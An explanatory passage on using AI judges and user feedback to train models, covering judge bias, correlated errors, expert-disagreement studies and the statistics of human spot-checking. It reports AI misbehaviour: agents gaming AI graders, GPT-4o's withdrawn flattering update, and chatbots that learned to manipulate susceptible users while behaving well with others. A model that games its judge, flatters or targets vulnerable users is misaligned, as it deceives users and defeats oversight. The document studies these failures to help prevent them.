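An agreement rate doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes, though this matters more for training than the rate itself. For example, two judges might each agree with people 80% of the time. One errs at random, so with enough labels its errors average out and the reward model learns the right ranking. The other errs only when the worse answer sounds more confident, which happens in a fifth of the pairs. A reward model trained on its labels learns to favor confidence, and more labels reinforce this.

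### Judges that share the agent's faults

One such systematic error is a preference for the judge's own style. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but the researchers had too little data to be sure that this was self-preference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work and found that models still preferred their own output to better human work.

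Adding a second AI judge helps less than expected, because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 20% of the time if they all fail on the same pairs, despite using three times as many judgments as a single judge. The vote among 50 coaches in Ji and Chen's study worked because many of the coaches' errors were different.

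An agent can also overoptimise for an AI judge's ratings, as described earlier for reward models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects this of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, though that may differ from what the user wanted. His description fits the failure well, but it is one user's impression rather than a measurement.

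### When experts can barely agree

A judge needs a standard to apply, and some tasks don't have a clear one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The team began with 135 proposals that a language model had written in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers rated the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements that the researcher felt strongly confident about. The team then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often each proposal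 could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimates that other researchers agree with their labels 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at its lowest.

Some of the models' errors had recognisable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

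General ability doesn't seem to be enough for this task. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

When the team posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. The team accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader thought that neither side had enough time, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both objections seem right. The result doesn't show that a model is worse than a researcher working alone, because single researchers barely agreed with each other.

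Models do much better when an experiment can settle the question. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, each with a measurable score, and a separate program carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human expert attempts. It needed less than half the computing to reach the same score and cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts. But designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. The model also had the help of seeing each experiment's results before choosing the next, which an AI judge lacks if it never learns how its choices turned out.

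### Learning from people who are already using the system

Cobot learned from people in a chat room who were mostly there to talk to each other. Chatbots now have many more users, and the most informative feedback is often what a user types after a response. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found explicit feedback, such as rephrasing a request, pointing out an error or saying thanks, in as many as 30% of the conversations they examined by hand.

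*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) turns such messages into training signals without a separate judge. In one example, the user had asked for a yes or no and got a longer answer, and complained "I said YES or NO only". The program goes back over the original answer and calculates, for each word or part of a word, how probable it would have been if the model had already seen the complaint:

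signal = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

Here x is the request, yᵢ is the word in question and o is the user's complaint. In a made-up case, the model answers "Yes, it opens at ten." The complaint raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.50 to 0.55, for a signal of +0.10, and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03, for a signal of −3.0. Training then barely changes the probability of "Yes" and teaches the model to stop after it.

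This is much more precise than a thumbs-down, which would also penalise the correct "Yes". But it works only if the model understands the complaint. If the user is mistaken and the model gives in, the training signal will reinforce the mistake.

Methods of this kind assume that users step in to get something better. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which adapts a chatbot to one person without changing the model's own weights, states this as

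E[R(new answer) − R(old answer) | the user gave feedback] > 0

where R is the user's satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly. On average, in other words, the answer after a correction should please the user more than the one before it. The paper also lists cases where this fails. The model may misunderstand the feedback, the user may want something different by then, or the follow-up may simply be the next step of the task. Someone who writes "now make it shorter" may be unhappy with the length or may need a second version for another purpose.

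The gains so far are uneven. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) collected feedback from two large sets of real chatbot conversations and tested whether a model learns more from what users said was wrong than just from knowing they were unhappy. It did on MT-Bench, a set of short questions that researchers wrote, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. This is discouraging because WildBench's questions are closer to what people need help with.

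### Who responds, and what silence means

Feedback from ordinary use comes only from users who choose to give it. As with Cobot, a few keen users may supply much of it, and a chatbot that weights every click equally will then learn mostly from them.

Unhappy users may also be more likely to speak up, which distorts the picture. In this invented example, 80% of a chatbot's answers are good. Users comment on 10% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones:

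| Out of 1,000 answers | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| User comments | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| User says nothing | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 80% |

Someone who reads only the comments would think that half the answers were bad. Silence raises the chance that an answer was good only slightly, from 80% to 86%. Not all 840 silent cases indicate approval, because in 120 of them the user gave up or didn't notice the error.

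Users' written reactions can also mislead. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users on the job, describes how a user may politely give up, writing something like "thanks anyway" when the problem remains unsolved. A program that treats gratitude as a sign of success would count this as one. The paper recommends trusting a user's verdict only when that user can check the result, as a traveller can with a booking but a patient usually can't with a diagnosis. It also recommends learning nothing from unclear reactions.

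The paper also suggests learning from what people do instead of what they say. When a customer politely gives up, the lack of a purchase can reveal the failure, and a returned item or cancelled booking can reveal a mistake that the user couldn't see at the time. This evidence comes late, and behaviour has its own biases, such as people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top of a list. It is still an open question whether a system can learn this way over a long period.

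### The pull towards pleasing users

Even honest ratings measure whether users liked an answer, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

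OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, just as the new reward did.

An agent can also learn to please different people in different ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would include two such users on average and would have a 13% chance of including none.

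Once researchers can measure flattery, they can train models against it, and AI can help find ways to do so. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including flattery and deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people had already built the tests for these failures.

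User feedback is probably safer for choosing which cases to check than as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has a section on how often the model states falsehoods in cases that users flagged. A flag can be useful even if the user was wrong about the answer, as long as someone else establishes the facts.

### The human work that remains

With an AI judge, people spend less time labeling individual outputs and more time writing the standard for grading them, which can be a lot of work. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. An AI judge can then apply the criteria to any number of models, so the work is more worthwhile when many agents share a task. One person teaching a robot at home may have to settle for a one-sentence standard.

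People also have to settle disputes, some of which are easier than others. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A short conversation can fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views of what matters. More labels won't resolve a difference in values, so someone with authority has to decide which view the judge should apply.

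Careful human labels for such tasks take a lot of expert time. Baig and colleagues describe a schedule in which four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every five questions, which comes to 90 hours of work for all 45. That is nearly an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final test, whereas a person can compare a pair of robot clips in a few seconds.

By checking about 100 randomly chosen labels from an AI judge, people can estimate to within 10 percentage points how often it agrees with them. Halving that margin to 5 points takes about 400 checks.

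*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for correcting the judge's results with the same checks. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers, and a person checks a random 400 of them. The person rejects 40 that the judge approved and approves 12 that the judge rejected. The judge's approval rate is too high by 28 in 400, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 73%, give or take about 3.6 points. Without the judge, a person would need to check about 600 answers for the same precision, so a judge that agrees with people 87% of the time saves a third of the work.

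Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Developers of the most capable models often face this limit because they have no better model to use as a judge. The proof applies to measuring a model's quality, however, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a flawed judge may still save far more labels in training.

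Rare, serious errors are much harder to find by random checking. If a person checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 checks with no errors, or 33 hours at 4 seconds each.

It therefore makes sense to send people the cases where they are most likely to help. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a program to decide which comparisons should go to people and which to an AI. Reward models trained on the resulting mix of labels scored 7 to 13% higher on a standard test than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

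A simpler rule is to send people the pairs on which the judge changes its answer when the order changes, or on which two judges disagree. This rule misses errors that all the judges share, so people also have to check some pairs at random. The checks have to continue during training, because an agent that has learned to exploit its judge will produce answers that weren't in the first sample.
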